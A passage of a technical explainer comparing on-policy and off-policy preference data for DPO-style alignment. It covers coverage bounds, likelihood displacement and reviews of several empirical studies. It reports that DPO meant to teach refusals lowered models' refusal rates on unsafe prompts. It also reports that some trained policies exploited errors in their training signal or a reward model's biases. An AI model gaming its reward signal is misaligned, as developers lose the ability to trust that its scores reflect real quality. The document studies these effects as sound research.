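With $n$ offline pairs from the starting model and a coverage coefficient of $C$, any learning method, including DPO, provably has a worst-case error in the weights at least proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, so an offline method needs about $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. On-policy DPO needs about $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ or $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, whichever is larger, where $R$ is an upper bound on the distance between the ideal weights and the starting ones.

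The "exponential separation in overhead" in the paper refers to the factor that multiplies $C$. Offline it is $1/\varepsilon^2$, and on-policy it is roughly $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. The first is an exponential function of the second. The total number of pairs does not differ exponentially, because on-policy training also needs $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs. The table ignores constants, smaller logarithmic factors and the number of features, and uses $R=10$ and $C=e^{10}$, or about 22,000:

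| Target error | Offline pairs | On-policy pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 million | 100,000 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 220 million | 1 million | 220 |
| 0.001 | 22 billion | 100 million | 220 |

The saving grows, then levels off at $C/R^2$. A factor of 220 is still large, but it comes from a worst case in which the starting model almost never writes some of the responses that matter.

Both methods need about $C$ pairs at the start. If the best response appears once in 22,000 samples, an on-policy learner must also wait to sample it. Kim, Yun and colleagues propose taking half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to cover the features well. In their theory, this removes the dependence on $C$ and needs only two rounds, so carefully chosen off-policy data can solve this early problem with on-policy sampling. But designing that distribution would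 require comparing the features of every possible response, which isn't feasible for ordinary text, and the paper's main experiments don't test it.

The experiments compare on-policy DPO with off-policy DPO, which makes repeated passes over the first batch. On Reddit summaries, averaged over five runs, the on-policy model kept improving for five rounds, while the off-policy model levelled off and began to decline after its first pass. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, three on-policy rounds raised the length-controlled win rate from 32.0% to 45.4%, while three off-policy passes raised it to 41.3%. These results fit the theory but don't isolate the effect of coverage, because the on-policy models also received new judgements in every round.

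### Why the chosen response can become less likely

In the toy example, the paragraph lost probability although people preferred it. The same thing happens in real models. *DPO-Shift* (2025) measured the log probabilities of chosen and rejected test responses before and after DPO, and both fell sharply. The loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between them. If the chosen response falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 0.1%, their ratio grows 50-fold and the loss falls.

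Some decline in the log probability of the chosen responses is unavoidable if they are typical of the reference model. *MaPPO* (2025) describes an argument for this from a later paper by Rafailov and colleagues. The average change in log probability over the reference model's own samples is the negative of a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. Suppose the reference model gives two responses 50% each and the policy shifts to 90% and 10%. Their log probabilities change by +0.59 and −1.61, an average of −0.51. Fine-tuning the model on the chosen responses first, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend for old datasets, makes those responses more typical of the reference model. Song and colleagues object that the reference model usually writes both responses in a pair, so the chosen ones are not a typical sample.

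#### Similar responses

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the decline likelihood displacement and showed that it can occur with a single prompt and one-word responses. They trained three models to prefer one word over another as a reply to a statement. The table shows the largest drop in the chosen word's probability, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen word's probability | Other words that gained |
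|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% to 1% | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% to 44% | "Yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% to 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% to 3% | Variants of "yes" |

The last case is harmless because the replacements mean the same thing. In the first three, training the model to prefer one word over a similar one made words with a different or opposite meaning more likely.

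A simplified language model that places words on a single scale of negativity shows how this can happen. If "Yes" is at −2, "No" at 2 and "Never" at 3, the model can favour "No" over "Never" only by shifting towards lower values, which favours "Yes" most of all. Real models represent each word with thousands of numbers, but the same principle applies. Training pushes the model in the direction of the chosen word's numbers minus the rejected word's. This subtraction cancels whatever the two words share, and the remaining direction may match a third word better than the chosen one.

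For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

Here $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal representations at each token of the chosen and rejected responses. A higher CHES score means more similar responses. In tests on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, groups with higher scores had larger drops in the chosen responses' log probabilities. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the drops.

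Two samples from one model are often similar, so on-policy data can make this problem worse. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from Gemma-2B-IT and two from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and labeled refusals as preferred over compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. DPO lowered Llama's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, although the training was meant only to teach the models to refuse.

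The refusal rate did not drop when the model was trained on pairs that other models had written and people had labelled. The change of authorship may not be the reason, because these pairs also differed from the original on-policy pairs in their labels and probably in how much the two responses contrasted. Training on only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate, even though those pairs were on-policy.

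#### Unlikely rejected responses

Off-policy pairs have a problem of their own. Once two responses diverge, DPO lowers the later tokens of the rejected response in contexts that the chosen response doesn't share. The effect depends on how likely those tokens already were. Here is one large training step that lowers a single token, with four possible next tokens:

| Token | Before | After lowering S | After lowering P |
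|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 77.5% | 31.5% |
| Q | 20% | 11.6% | 34.9% |
| R | 19% | 10.8% | 32.5% |
| S | 1% | 0.05% | 1.2% |

When a training step pushes down a token that is already very unlikely, that token has almost no probability to give up. But the step also raises the other tokens' underlying scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely token gains probability at the expense of the rest. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. Pushing down the most likely token instead frees probability for the others. The first case is more likely with off-policy rejected responses, and the second with on-policy ones. The paper proposes fine-tuning the model on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones before DPO, so that the rejected responses are no longer so unlikely. In its experiments, other responses then lost probability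 more slowly.

A simulation in *3D-Properties* (2024) supports the same conclusion. On-policy responses started with a likelihood of 0.12 and off-policy responses with 0.02. Unseen responses received the least probability when both the chosen and the rejected response were on-policy.

Developers can also add a loss term that rewards the model for giving the chosen response a high probability. In a toy case in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), ordinary DPO drove the probabilities of both responses towards zero, and adding this term prevented that. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, a similar term stopped the refusal rate from dropping but raised it less than filtering did.

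#### When the decline is useful

A drop in the probability of the dataset's responses can be a good sign if the best response isn't in the dataset. In the toy example, the essay would have been a good result if people had preferred five-page answers. Song and colleagues give a similar example with three responses, each described by two features, and only two of the responses are in the data. The feature weights as printed make the unseen response the worst of the three, so it should lose probability. The argument works if the weights are swapped. The true scores are then 1 and 5.5 for the two responses in the data and 10 for the unseen one, and with $\beta$ at 1 the ideal policy gives the unseen response a probability of 98.9%.

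They also ran a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features, in which the 10,000 preference pairs covered only the first 50 responses. Both DPO and reinforcement learning lowered the average probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best response, which was not in the data. When they removed the shared features, DPO still moved probability to unseen responses, but regardless of their quality. The decline alone therefore doesn't show whether training is going well, and a developer has to sample the policy to see what has replaced the preferred responses.

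### The vanishing-gradient argument

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim against off-policy data in *P²-DPO*. Their training method aims to stop models that answer questions about images from describing things that aren't there. They argue that DPO can't learn from a chosen response that the reference model would almost never write, because the gradient, the signal that updates the model, vanishes.

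The DPO gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(s_l - s_w)$, where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. Each implicit reward compares the response's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model.

At the start of training, an off-policy pair has the same weight as any other pair. The policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero however rare the responses are, and the weight is $\sigma(0)$, or one-half. The argument that the weight goes to zero as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$ approaches zero, because the implicit reward $s_w$ goes to infinity, holds only if the policy's own probability stays fixed.

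DPO's weight on a pair falls only when training has widened the gap between the scores of its two responses. This happens to on-policy pairs too, and it is how DPO avoids overtraining on pairs the model already ranks correctly. But *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) found that when the rejected response is easy to recognise as bad, the weighting often fails to suppress its gradient fully, which leaves a large and noisy update.

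The limit is real, because DPO rewards relative improvement. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the rejected response's probability stays constant. A short answer that starts at one in a million can rise to 50% while the pair's gradient weight is still 21%. If the answer starts at $10^{-25}$, the weight falls to 1% once training has multiplied its probability by $10^{20}$, when the model would still write it only once in 100,000 attempts.

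The ideal policy has a similar limit. It multiplies the reference probabilities by a factor that depends on the score, as Zeng and colleagues also show. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, no response can become more than about 490 million times as likely. An answer that starts at $10^{-25}$ would therefore stay below $10^{-16}$, which is still too unlikely to be sampled in practice.

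In *P²-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues count a response as on-policy if its probability under the reference model exceeds a small constant. But a 100-token response whose tokens each had a probability of 50% has a total probability of about $10^{-30}$, even if the model has just written it. Any fixed threshold therefore sorts responses by length as well as by whether the model wrote them.

The KL penalty confines the ideal policy to responses that the reference model could write, but Song and colleagues' counterexample shows that DPO's loss doesn't guarantee this for the trained policy.

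### What a model's own samples can't teach

On-policy data is limited because people can choose only among the kinds of answer the model writes, however good their judgment is. If the model hasn't learned that heat sets a wine stain, their choices can make its answers clearer and more polite but can't teach it to warn against using the dryer.

The same applies to skills that the model rarely uses. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, eight samples will include a solution only 0.8% of the time, and 1,000 samples will include one 63% of the time. Long solutions are harder to sample because every step has to be right. If a proof needs ten steps and the model has a 20% chance of getting each one right, it completes the proof about once in ten million attempts. A worked solution from a person or a stronger model would give it all ten steps.

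*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two effects of training. "Effective support expansion" gives the model access to useful behaviours that it did not reliably produce before. "Policy reshaping" improves the choice among behaviours already within reach. On-policy training mostly reshapes the policy, since it can reward only responses that the model generates. Off-policy data can expand the model's effective support, because it may come from a source with knowledge that the model lacks.

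Coverage theory supports this. Kim, Yun and colleagues note that if another model wrote the data, their lower bound depends on how well that model, rather than the policy being trained, covers the ideal policy. If the ideal policy gives a response half the time and the policy being trained gives it once in a thousand times, the ratio of those probabilities is 500. If a stronger model wrote the data and gives that response one time in five, the ratio is 2.5.

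The boundary between the two effects isn't fixed. A round of on-policy training can raise a success rate from one in 1,000 to one in ten, and the next round may then include combinations that were previously too rare to appear. Help during sampling can also produce answers that the model wouldn't normally give. For some of their pairs, Zhang, Li and colleagues show the model the image and a crop of the relevant part to get the chosen response, then partly erase that part to get the rejected one. For the others, the rejected response comes from a noisy copy of the image, and the chosen one comes from the original, with a sampling method that favours words the model gives a higher probability with the clean image than with the noisy one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues also note that strong guidance during on-policy training can help a model reach reasoning that was previously too hard for it.

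Including another model's response in a preference pair does not by itself teach a new skill. Zhao, Wang and colleagues class offline preference training as mostly reshaping existing abilities, even though its data is off-policy. DPO compares each response's probability with its probability under the reference model, so a very unlikely response can become many times more likely and still be rare. Supervised fine-tuning does not have this limit, because its loss contains no reference model. A developer who wants to add a missing skill can therefore fine-tune on outside demonstrations first, then collect the model's own responses once it uses the skill often enough for judges to see both good and bad attempts.

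## Experiments comparing on-policy and off-policy data

There are theoretical reasons for and against on-policy responses, but measuring how much difference they make to a real model takes an experiment. The experiment needs to change the source of the responses while keeping the prompts, the judge and the training method the same. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this kind, carried out at Google DeepMind.

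### The DeepMind study

The study needed far more judgements than people could supply, so a large model stood in for them:

1. The researchers took four public preference datasets, which cover summaries, helpful answers, harmless answers and votes from Chatbot Arena.
2. They trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters on the original labels. It then relabelled the pairs, and the researchers treated its verdicts as the truth.
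3. An offline learner with 770 million parameters trained directly on the relabelled pairs.
4. For the online learner, the researchers first trained a small preference model, also with 770 million parameters, on the same relabelled pairs. The learner then wrote two responses to each prompt with its current weights, and the small preference model chose between them.
5. The golden model compared each learner's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent.

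This design gives online training no extra information about the golden model's preferences. Both methods depend on the same relabelled pairs, and online training uses them only indirectly, through a small preference model that makes mistakes. If online training still does better, something other than extra information must explain it.

Both learners used the same loss, identity preference optimization (IPO). In terms of the implicit rewards $s_w$ and $s_l$ from DPO, it is:

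$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(s_w - s_l - \tfrac{1}{2})^2\big]$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a gap of exactly one-half and rises beyond it. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the setting for the online runs, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's has to grow about 148-fold to reach that gap. This form of IPO follows the paper's appendix; the main text gives $\beta/2$ as the target for the unscaled gap, which would make a larger $\beta$ loosen the constraint instead of tightening it. Tang and colleagues avoided PPO because it needs the policy's own samples and so has no obvious offline version.

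The online and offline learners were compared at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. In every case, the win rate first rose as the policy moved away from that model, then fell because the policy began to exploit errors in its training signal. At the same divergence, the online learner generally won more often. Its best win rate was also higher on all four datasets, by a larger margin for summaries and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena.

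Tuning doesn't explain the result, because the researchers tried several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths for the offline learner but used one fixed group of settings for the online learner. The study compared the two at equal divergence but didn't try to equalise computing time. Online training needs additional compute for the preference model and for all the sampling.

### Replaying the online data

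The online learner trains on responses from thousands of successive versions of itself, so its data may cover more kinds of answer. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved everything the online learner had trained on, including the small preference model's labels, and gave it to a new learner. The new learner repeats the online run almost exactly when it receives the data in the original order, because it starts from the same weights and makes the same updates.

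They then shuffled the saved data. It still contained the same prompts, responses and verdicts, but most of the responses no longer came from a model close to the learner's current weights. Overall, training on the shuffled data improved little on ordinary offline training, so coverage, in the sense of what the whole dataset contains, couldn't explain the gap. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where the shuffled data came much closer to the online result.

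Partial shuffling shows how delay affected the learner's performance, which stayed about the same under light shuffling and fell sharply as the shuffling increased. On-policy sampling therefore doesn't have to be exact. However, the paper describes the amount of shuffling that did little harm only as small and doesn't convert it into training steps, so a developer can't use the result to decide when responses are too old.

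### Stronger responses and better classification

Shuffling moves some of the online learner's weak early responses to the end of training, where they might undo the new learner's earlier progress. To test whether weak responses were the problem, Tang and colleagues sampled both responses in each pair from the finished online policy, which had a very high win rate, and labelled the pairs with the golden model. An offline learner trained on these pairs improved only slightly on the SFT model and performed far worse than the policy that generated the responses.

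The researchers present this as a case that existing theory gets wrong, because IPO should produce a policy that improves on the source of its data. The theory's guarantee is weaker than that. IPO maximizes the win rate against the source minus $\beta$ times the policy's divergence from the SFT model. A policy that copied the source would win 50% of the time and incur a penalty of $\beta$ times the source's divergence, so the theory guarantees a win rate of only 50% minus that penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the source's divergence is 5, the guaranteed win rate is 0%.

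Another possible explanation is that the online learner has a more accurate judge of responses. The small preference models reached about 70–90% accuracy on their training data, while offline policies, which can also classify responses through their implicit rewards, peaked at about 70%. But in the shuffled replay, the new learner also had the small preference model's labels, and it still fell behind.

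Policies that classified responses more accurately also didn't write better ones. On the original pairs, offline policies predicted the winner 60–70% of the time. Online policies did so slightly less than 50% of the time, no better than chance, yet they wrote better responses. Among the offline policies alone, accuracy had almost no relation to win rate. As with DPO, a policy can separate the two responses while making both less likely. The chosen responses became less likely in all the runs, and their probability fell most in the offline runs.

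### Loss function, model size and starting point

Tang and colleagues tested whether the gap came from comparing two responses by replacing IPO with a loss that only imitates the better response of each pair. Online training kept its advantage except on Chatbot Arena, where offline training did slightly better at high divergences. With this loss, however, the shuffled replay matched online training, so coverage may explain the gap for imitation but not for IPO.

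Larger models narrowed the gap between online and offline training but didn't remove it. The researchers trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters against the same small preference model. On two of the three tasks, the shuffled replay came much closer to online training as the policy grew, while ordinary offline training caught up more slowly. This weakens the case against coverage as an explanation for the gap, since the evidence for that case comes mainly from 770-million-parameter models.

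The last experiment varied who wrote the offline pairs. The golden model labelled all of them:

| Who wrote the two responses | Closeness to the SFT model | Offline result |
|---|---|---|
| The original sources, which the SFT model had learnt to imitate | Both close | Among the best |
| The SFT model and the online policy after 800 steps | One close | Among the best |
| The online policy after 800 steps and after 4,000 steps | Neither close | Worse |
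| The online policy after 4,000 steps, twice | Neither close | Worse |

The responses from steps 800 and 4,000 differ greatly in quality, but pairing them helped less than using pairs with at least one response from near the starting model. Which of the top two datasets did better depended on the task.

These results are strong evidence that neither response quality nor classification accuracy alone is a sufficient explanation. Responses from the starting model also helped the offline learner, which suggests a practical improvement that doesn't require sampling at every step.

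### Conflicting comparisons

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion, that a model learns more from its own mediocre responses than from responses written elsewhere. According to Tang and colleagues, the paper also found that online methods have no clear advantage when the offline data already includes the responses the reward model scores highest. For example, new samples add little if a dataset is full of wine-stain answers that include the warning about tumble-drying. Li and Khashabi object that these experiments used a controlled setting unlike the training of real chatbots.

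Two other studies from 2024 differ on the size of the benefit. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, by Xu, Fu and colleagues, found that PPO beat DPO, while *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, by Ivison and colleagues, found a smaller difference. According to Li and Khashabi, PPO's advantage in the second study was largest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the two methods scored about the same on general tests such as MMLU, which covers many academic subjects.

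Neither study held the algorithm fixed. PPO trains on the policy's own responses, but it also uses a separate reward model and a different loss, and it learns to estimate the final score of an unfinished response. Any of these differences could improve its results. Xu and colleagues also concentrated on improving the implementation of PPO, so their result may partly reflect unequal effort on the two methods.

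Comparing PPO with DPO also can't show whose responses people should judge, because PPO's reward model can learn from the same existing preference pairs as DPO. The main experiment by Tang and colleagues has the same limit, since it shows only the value of fresh responses during training, after the labels have been collected.

### Gains that depend on the task

Li and Khashabi inferred from these conflicting results that on-policy data might help mainly with questions that have right or wrong answers. Ivison and colleagues had found the largest gains in mathematics, while the DeepMind study had found the smallest gap on Chatbot Arena, where users ask all kinds of questions.

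To test this, they ran DPO with the same prompts on pairs from different sources. A reward model with 27 billion parameters scored the responses, and the best and worst formed each pair. They then sorted the AlpacaEval 2 questions by type and compared the length-controlled win rates of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after each kind of training:

| Type of question | On-policy DPO compared with off-policy DPO |
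|---|---|
| Programming | +7.02 points |
| Mathematics | +5.72 points |
| Creative writing | −2.85 points |
| Personal recommendations | −3.29 points |

Response length didn't explain the pattern, since the on-policy advantage did not grow with longer answers. The differences are still uncertain because each question type makes up only part of the benchmark. In a category of 100 questions, a single win rate has a standard error of four or five points. The win rates also reflect an AI judge's preferences, so a gain in mathematics doesn't necessarily mean more correct solutions. None of the study's other eight benchmarks is devoted to mathematics or programming.

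Across all the questions, the two kinds of data gave nearly equal results. The table shows length-controlled win rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the SFT version of Tulu 3, with prompts from UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. HyPO, a method from Song and colleagues, extends off-policy DPO with a penalty on the current policy's samples.

| Training | Tulu 3, UltraFeedback | Tulu 3, HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.1, UltraFeedback | Llama 3.1, HelpSteer2 |
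|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.52% | 8.52% | 24.36% | 24.36% |
| Off-policy DPO | 14.23% | 14.74% | 27.87% | 24.81% |
| On-policy DPO | 15.17% | 15.26% | 27.28% | 25.09% |
| HyPO | 18.11% | 18.19% | 27.91% | 27.15% |
| Half of each | 20.64% | 21.11% | 29.41% | 29.12% |

On-policy and off-policy DPO never differ by more than a point, and their average scores on the other eight benchmarks are within half a point of each other in every column.

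### Mixing the two kinds of data

The last row of the table shows SIMPLEMIX, the method the paper is named after. It draws responses from the starting model and the off-policy dataset with equal probability, then runs ordinary DPO. Mixing gave the best result in all four columns, and the mixed models did reasonably well on both technical and open-ended questions. The total number of pairs stays the same, so the improvement doesn't come from more data.

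The paper's headline gain of 6.03 points over training on a single source is the average for Tulu 3 alone. The average gain is about 3.0 points for Llama 3.1 and about 4.5 for both models together. In the column with the smallest gain, mixing beats off-policy DPO by only 1.5 points, which is about the size of the chance error on the full benchmark.

Li and Khashabi also tried other proportions, and an equal split worked best for both models. Many different models wrote the UltraFeedback responses, so most of the benefit could have come from variety. To test this, they made the model's own samples more varied. Asking Llama 3.1 for responses unlike its earlier ones gave a win rate of 21.41% after DPO, below the 24.36% it had before any training. Sampling at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3 gave win rates between 26.2% and 26.9%. According to the reward model, the forced variety had lowered the quality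 of the responses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had much more success with prompting for diversity, but they aimed to represent different values, not to raise general quality.

Quality also turned out to be the best guide to which off-policy pairs to keep. Li and Khashabi compared four ways of choosing a fraction of UltraFeedback:

- the highest total reward for the two responses
- the highest probability under the starting model, as a measure of how on-policy the pair is
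- the largest gap in reward
- the least similarity between the responses

Choosing by total reward gave the best results for every fraction from 10% to 40%, but not for 50%. Mixing the top 40% with an equal amount of on-policy data raised the win rate further. This seems to contradict the DeepMind study, in which high-quality responses helped little and closeness to the starting model mattered most. The results may differ because the DeepMind team took its strong responses from one heavily trained policy, while UltraFeedback's best responses come from many models.

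### Gains that depend on the model

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found much larger differences between the two kinds of data, in both directions. They trained three models with DPO for two rounds. In each round, the model received either off-policy responses from UltraFeedback or two responses per prompt that it had written at the start of that round. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both kinds. Zephyr-7B here is an SFT version of Mistral-7B, and Phi-2 is a 2.7-billion-parameter model that the researchers fine-tuned themselves. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the first-round gains in brackets:

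| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.59% | 8.12% | 5.81% |
| Off-policy | 27.73% (+3.14) | 20.77% (+12.65) | 5.97% (+0.16) |
| On-policy | 34.04% (+9.45) | 13.70% (+5.58) | 4.21% (−1.60) |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.83% | 23.77% | 6.44% |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.57% | 33.28% | 4.92% |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.36% | 22.22% | 5.73% |
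| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.52% | 19.16% | 5.55% |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback. Order made a large difference for Zephyr, which scored 33.28% after a round of off-policy data followed by a round of on-policy data, and 22.22% after the reverse. Llama-3 did best with its own responses in both rounds.

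The Phi-2 results are weaker evidence. At win rates of about 6%, the standard error on 805 questions is about 0.8 points, so several of the differences between them could be noise. The results do suggest that neither kind of data helped Phi-2 much.

Some of Zephyr's early gain may come from learning to write longer answers. One off-policy round more than doubled their average length, whereas one on-policy round increased it by about half. Zephyr's own samples were short, so they included few full answers to learn from. Controlling for length wouldn't remove a gain that came from fuller advice.

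### The two-stage hypothesis

Sun and colleagues explain the results by dividing alignment into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model has learned little about the judge's preferences and rarely generates a good response, so it needs diverse examples. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it already generates fairly good responses and learns more from high-quality ones. On this account, Llama-3 was in the second stage from the start, Zephyr entered it after a round of off-policy data, and Phi-2 stayed in the first.

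They tested the explanation by training Zephyr on responses from Llama-3. These are off-policy for Zephyr, but they are less diverse than UltraFeedback's by the researchers' measure, and GPT-4 Turbo judged them better. The table shows the gain in win rate from each source:

| Who wrote the responses | First round | Second round, after off-policy data |
|---|---|---|
| The UltraFeedback pool | +12.65 points | +3.00 points |
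| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +5.41 points | +8.55 points |
| Zephyr itself | +5.58 points | +12.51 points |

Llama-3's responses had almost the same effect as Zephyr's own in the first round and beat the pool in the second, so the properties of the responses mattered. Which model wrote them may also have mattered, because Zephyr's own responses gave four points more than Llama-3's in the second round.

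The evidence about diversity is less direct. Sun and colleagues measure diversity as the difference between the log probabilities that a model gives to the chosen and rejected responses, and track this difference during training. A large difference may mean that the two responses are different kinds of answer, but it may also mean that one is clumsy or that the model has already learnt to separate them.

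### A test for when to switch

To decide which data to use next, Sun and colleagues propose a boundary test:

1. Take 2,000 prompts for which off-policy responses exist, two for each prompt.
2. Have the current model write two responses of its own to each prompt.
3. Let the preference model compare each of the model's responses with each off-policy one, which makes four comparisons per prompt.
4. If the off-policy responses win more often, train on off-policy data. Otherwise, train on the model's own responses.

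They estimate the cost at 3.2% of one pass through the training data. At the start, the model's own responses won 62% of comparisons for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. After a round of off-policy data, Zephyr's share rose to 66%, so the test recommended a switch. (One caption defines the score as the off-policy share, but only the on-policy share fits the procedure and the conclusions.)

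The researchers first assigned each model to a stage according to which data had worked better, so the two stages alone only describe the results. A developer can run the test before training, so it can predict which data will work better. In the experiments above, it identified the better data in eight of nine cases. Sun and colleagues also tried two more models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, and repeated the original experiments with another loss, SLiC-HF. Across all 24 cases, the test was correct 22 times, if a difference of 0.09 points counts as a win.

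This record is less impressive than it looks. Some cases share a starting model and so have the same test result, and several differences are tiny. The test was right in 14 of the 16 second-round cases. A much simpler rule would have been right in 12, just by predicting that the kind of data that did better in the first round would do better again.

One of the two failures was serious. With SLiC-HF, the test pointed to on-policy data for Llama-3 after an off-policy round, but the win rate then fell from 28.88% to 12.66%. The other failure involved Zephyr after a round of training on its own data. Its responses won 58% of comparisons, but off-policy data helped it more. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of comparisons on another measure. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, and it implies that the test's outcome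 can depend on the judge.

The test also doesn't match the theory behind it. According to the theory, the first stage should use diverse data, but the test measures only which source writes better responses. Using the test at the start would presumably have led to choosing Llama-3's responses over Zephyr's own, but the two gave almost the same gain. The test is best seen as a quick check on whether a model has outgrown a dataset. Sun and colleagues leave gradual blending to future work, so it isn't clear whether their best order for Zephyr would beat an equal mixture of on-policy and off-policy data.

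### A multilingual comparison

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, applied the pairing rule from Xiao and colleagues to European languages. They translated 20,000 English prompts into six languages and had each model write 64 responses to every prompt. A reward model trained on English-only preference data chose the best response and one about two standard deviations below the mean. They then trained the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM with DPO on all seven languages together.

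To test off-policy data, they trained EuroLLM on responses from aya-3B, a smaller multilingual model. They also tried plain imitation of the highest-scoring response to each prompt. The table shows changes in EuroLLM's average score on EuroEval, a collection of language tests:

| Language | DPO on its own responses | DPO on aya-3B's | Imitating its own best | Imitating aya-3B's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
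| Danish | +1.1 | +1.7 | +1.3 | −6.3 |
| German | +1.2 | +0.5 | −0.9 | −3.4 |
| English | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −6.0 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | +0.3 | −2.1 | −6.4 |
| French | +0.8 | +0.1 | −2.7 | −7.5 |
| Italian | −1.3 | −0.1 | +5.0 | −7.4 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −10.3 |

For DPO, the on-policy and off-policy results in this table differ only slightly, although Zhang and colleagues describe the contrast as sharp. The average gain is 0.4 points with EuroLLM's own responses and 0.2 with aya-3B's, and the off-policy model did better in Danish and Italian. The source mattered much more for imitation, where the average change was about zero with EuroLLM's own responses and −6.8 points with aya-3B's.

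They conclude that the source of the data, not its quality, causes the difference. But the experiment didn't control for quality. Before training, aya-3B scored lower than EuroLLM in all seven languages, by 2.7 points in English and up to 16.6 in Danish. A model that imitates a weaker one is likely to get worse, whether or not the data is off-policy.

The sampling temperature may also have differed. In the main experiments, EuroLLM generated responses at a temperature of 0.7 and aya-3B at 0.1. If the off-policy test used the same settings, aya-3B's 64 responses to each prompt would have been very similar, leaving little contrast between preferred and rejected responses for DPO to use. A fair test would need another model about as capable as EuroLLM, sampled with the same settings.

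The same paper has a small result that goes against the DeepMind study. On Danish tasks, DPO on responses from the starting model raised EuroLLM's score by about 0.6 points, while online DPO, which uses new responses generated during training, left it within 0.2 points of the original. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the online model learnt to exploit the reward model's biases. They also had to reduce the number of responses per prompt from 64 to 16 for the online run, and they call the finding only suggestive.

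### Weaknesses the studies share

The studies used "on-policy" for different things, and they also differed in who gave the feedback:

| Study | Source of the on-policy responses | Feedback during training | Largest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | The current weights | A small preference model that learnt from the golden one | 11 billion parameters, but mostly 770 million |
| Li and Khashabi | The starting model | A 27-billion-parameter reward model | 8 billion |
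| Sun and colleagues | The model at the start of each round | PairRM, with 0.4 billion parameters | 8 billion |
| Zhang and colleagues | The starting model | An 8-billion-parameter reward model | 9 billion |

The same data can count as off-policy under one definition and on-policy under another. In the DeepMind study, the SFT model was trained on both responses in every pair, so the researchers treat the offline dataset as roughly equivalent to samples from that model. This makes the dataset nearly on-policy under Li and Khashabi's looser definition. Their finding that on-policy and off-policy DPO score about the same therefore doesn't contradict the DeepMind result, which concerns responses from the current weights.

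All the policies are small by the standards of current commercial models, and the DeepMind study found that the order of the data mattered less for larger policies on two of three tasks. A strong model may also have less to learn from a public dataset. UltraFeedback's responses come from models available in 2023, and Llama-3's own responses already scored higher on PairRM.

Automatic judges determined nearly all of the results. In the DeepMind study, the golden model both labeled the training data and judged the final outputs, so any quirk in its scoring would count as quality. Separate judges or tests evaluated the other preference-trained models, but AI judges have their own biases, and none of the main comparisons measured which model people preferred.

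An apparent benefit of on-policy data may also come from having more responses to choose from. A reward model that selects responses as well as labelling them can choose the best and worst of many new samples, whereas an old dataset offers only a few responses per prompt. The effect can be large. Xiao and colleagues gained 13 points with Llama-3-8B-Instruct by drawing five responses instead of two, which is about twice the first-round difference that Sun and colleagues found between on-policy and off-policy data for the same model.

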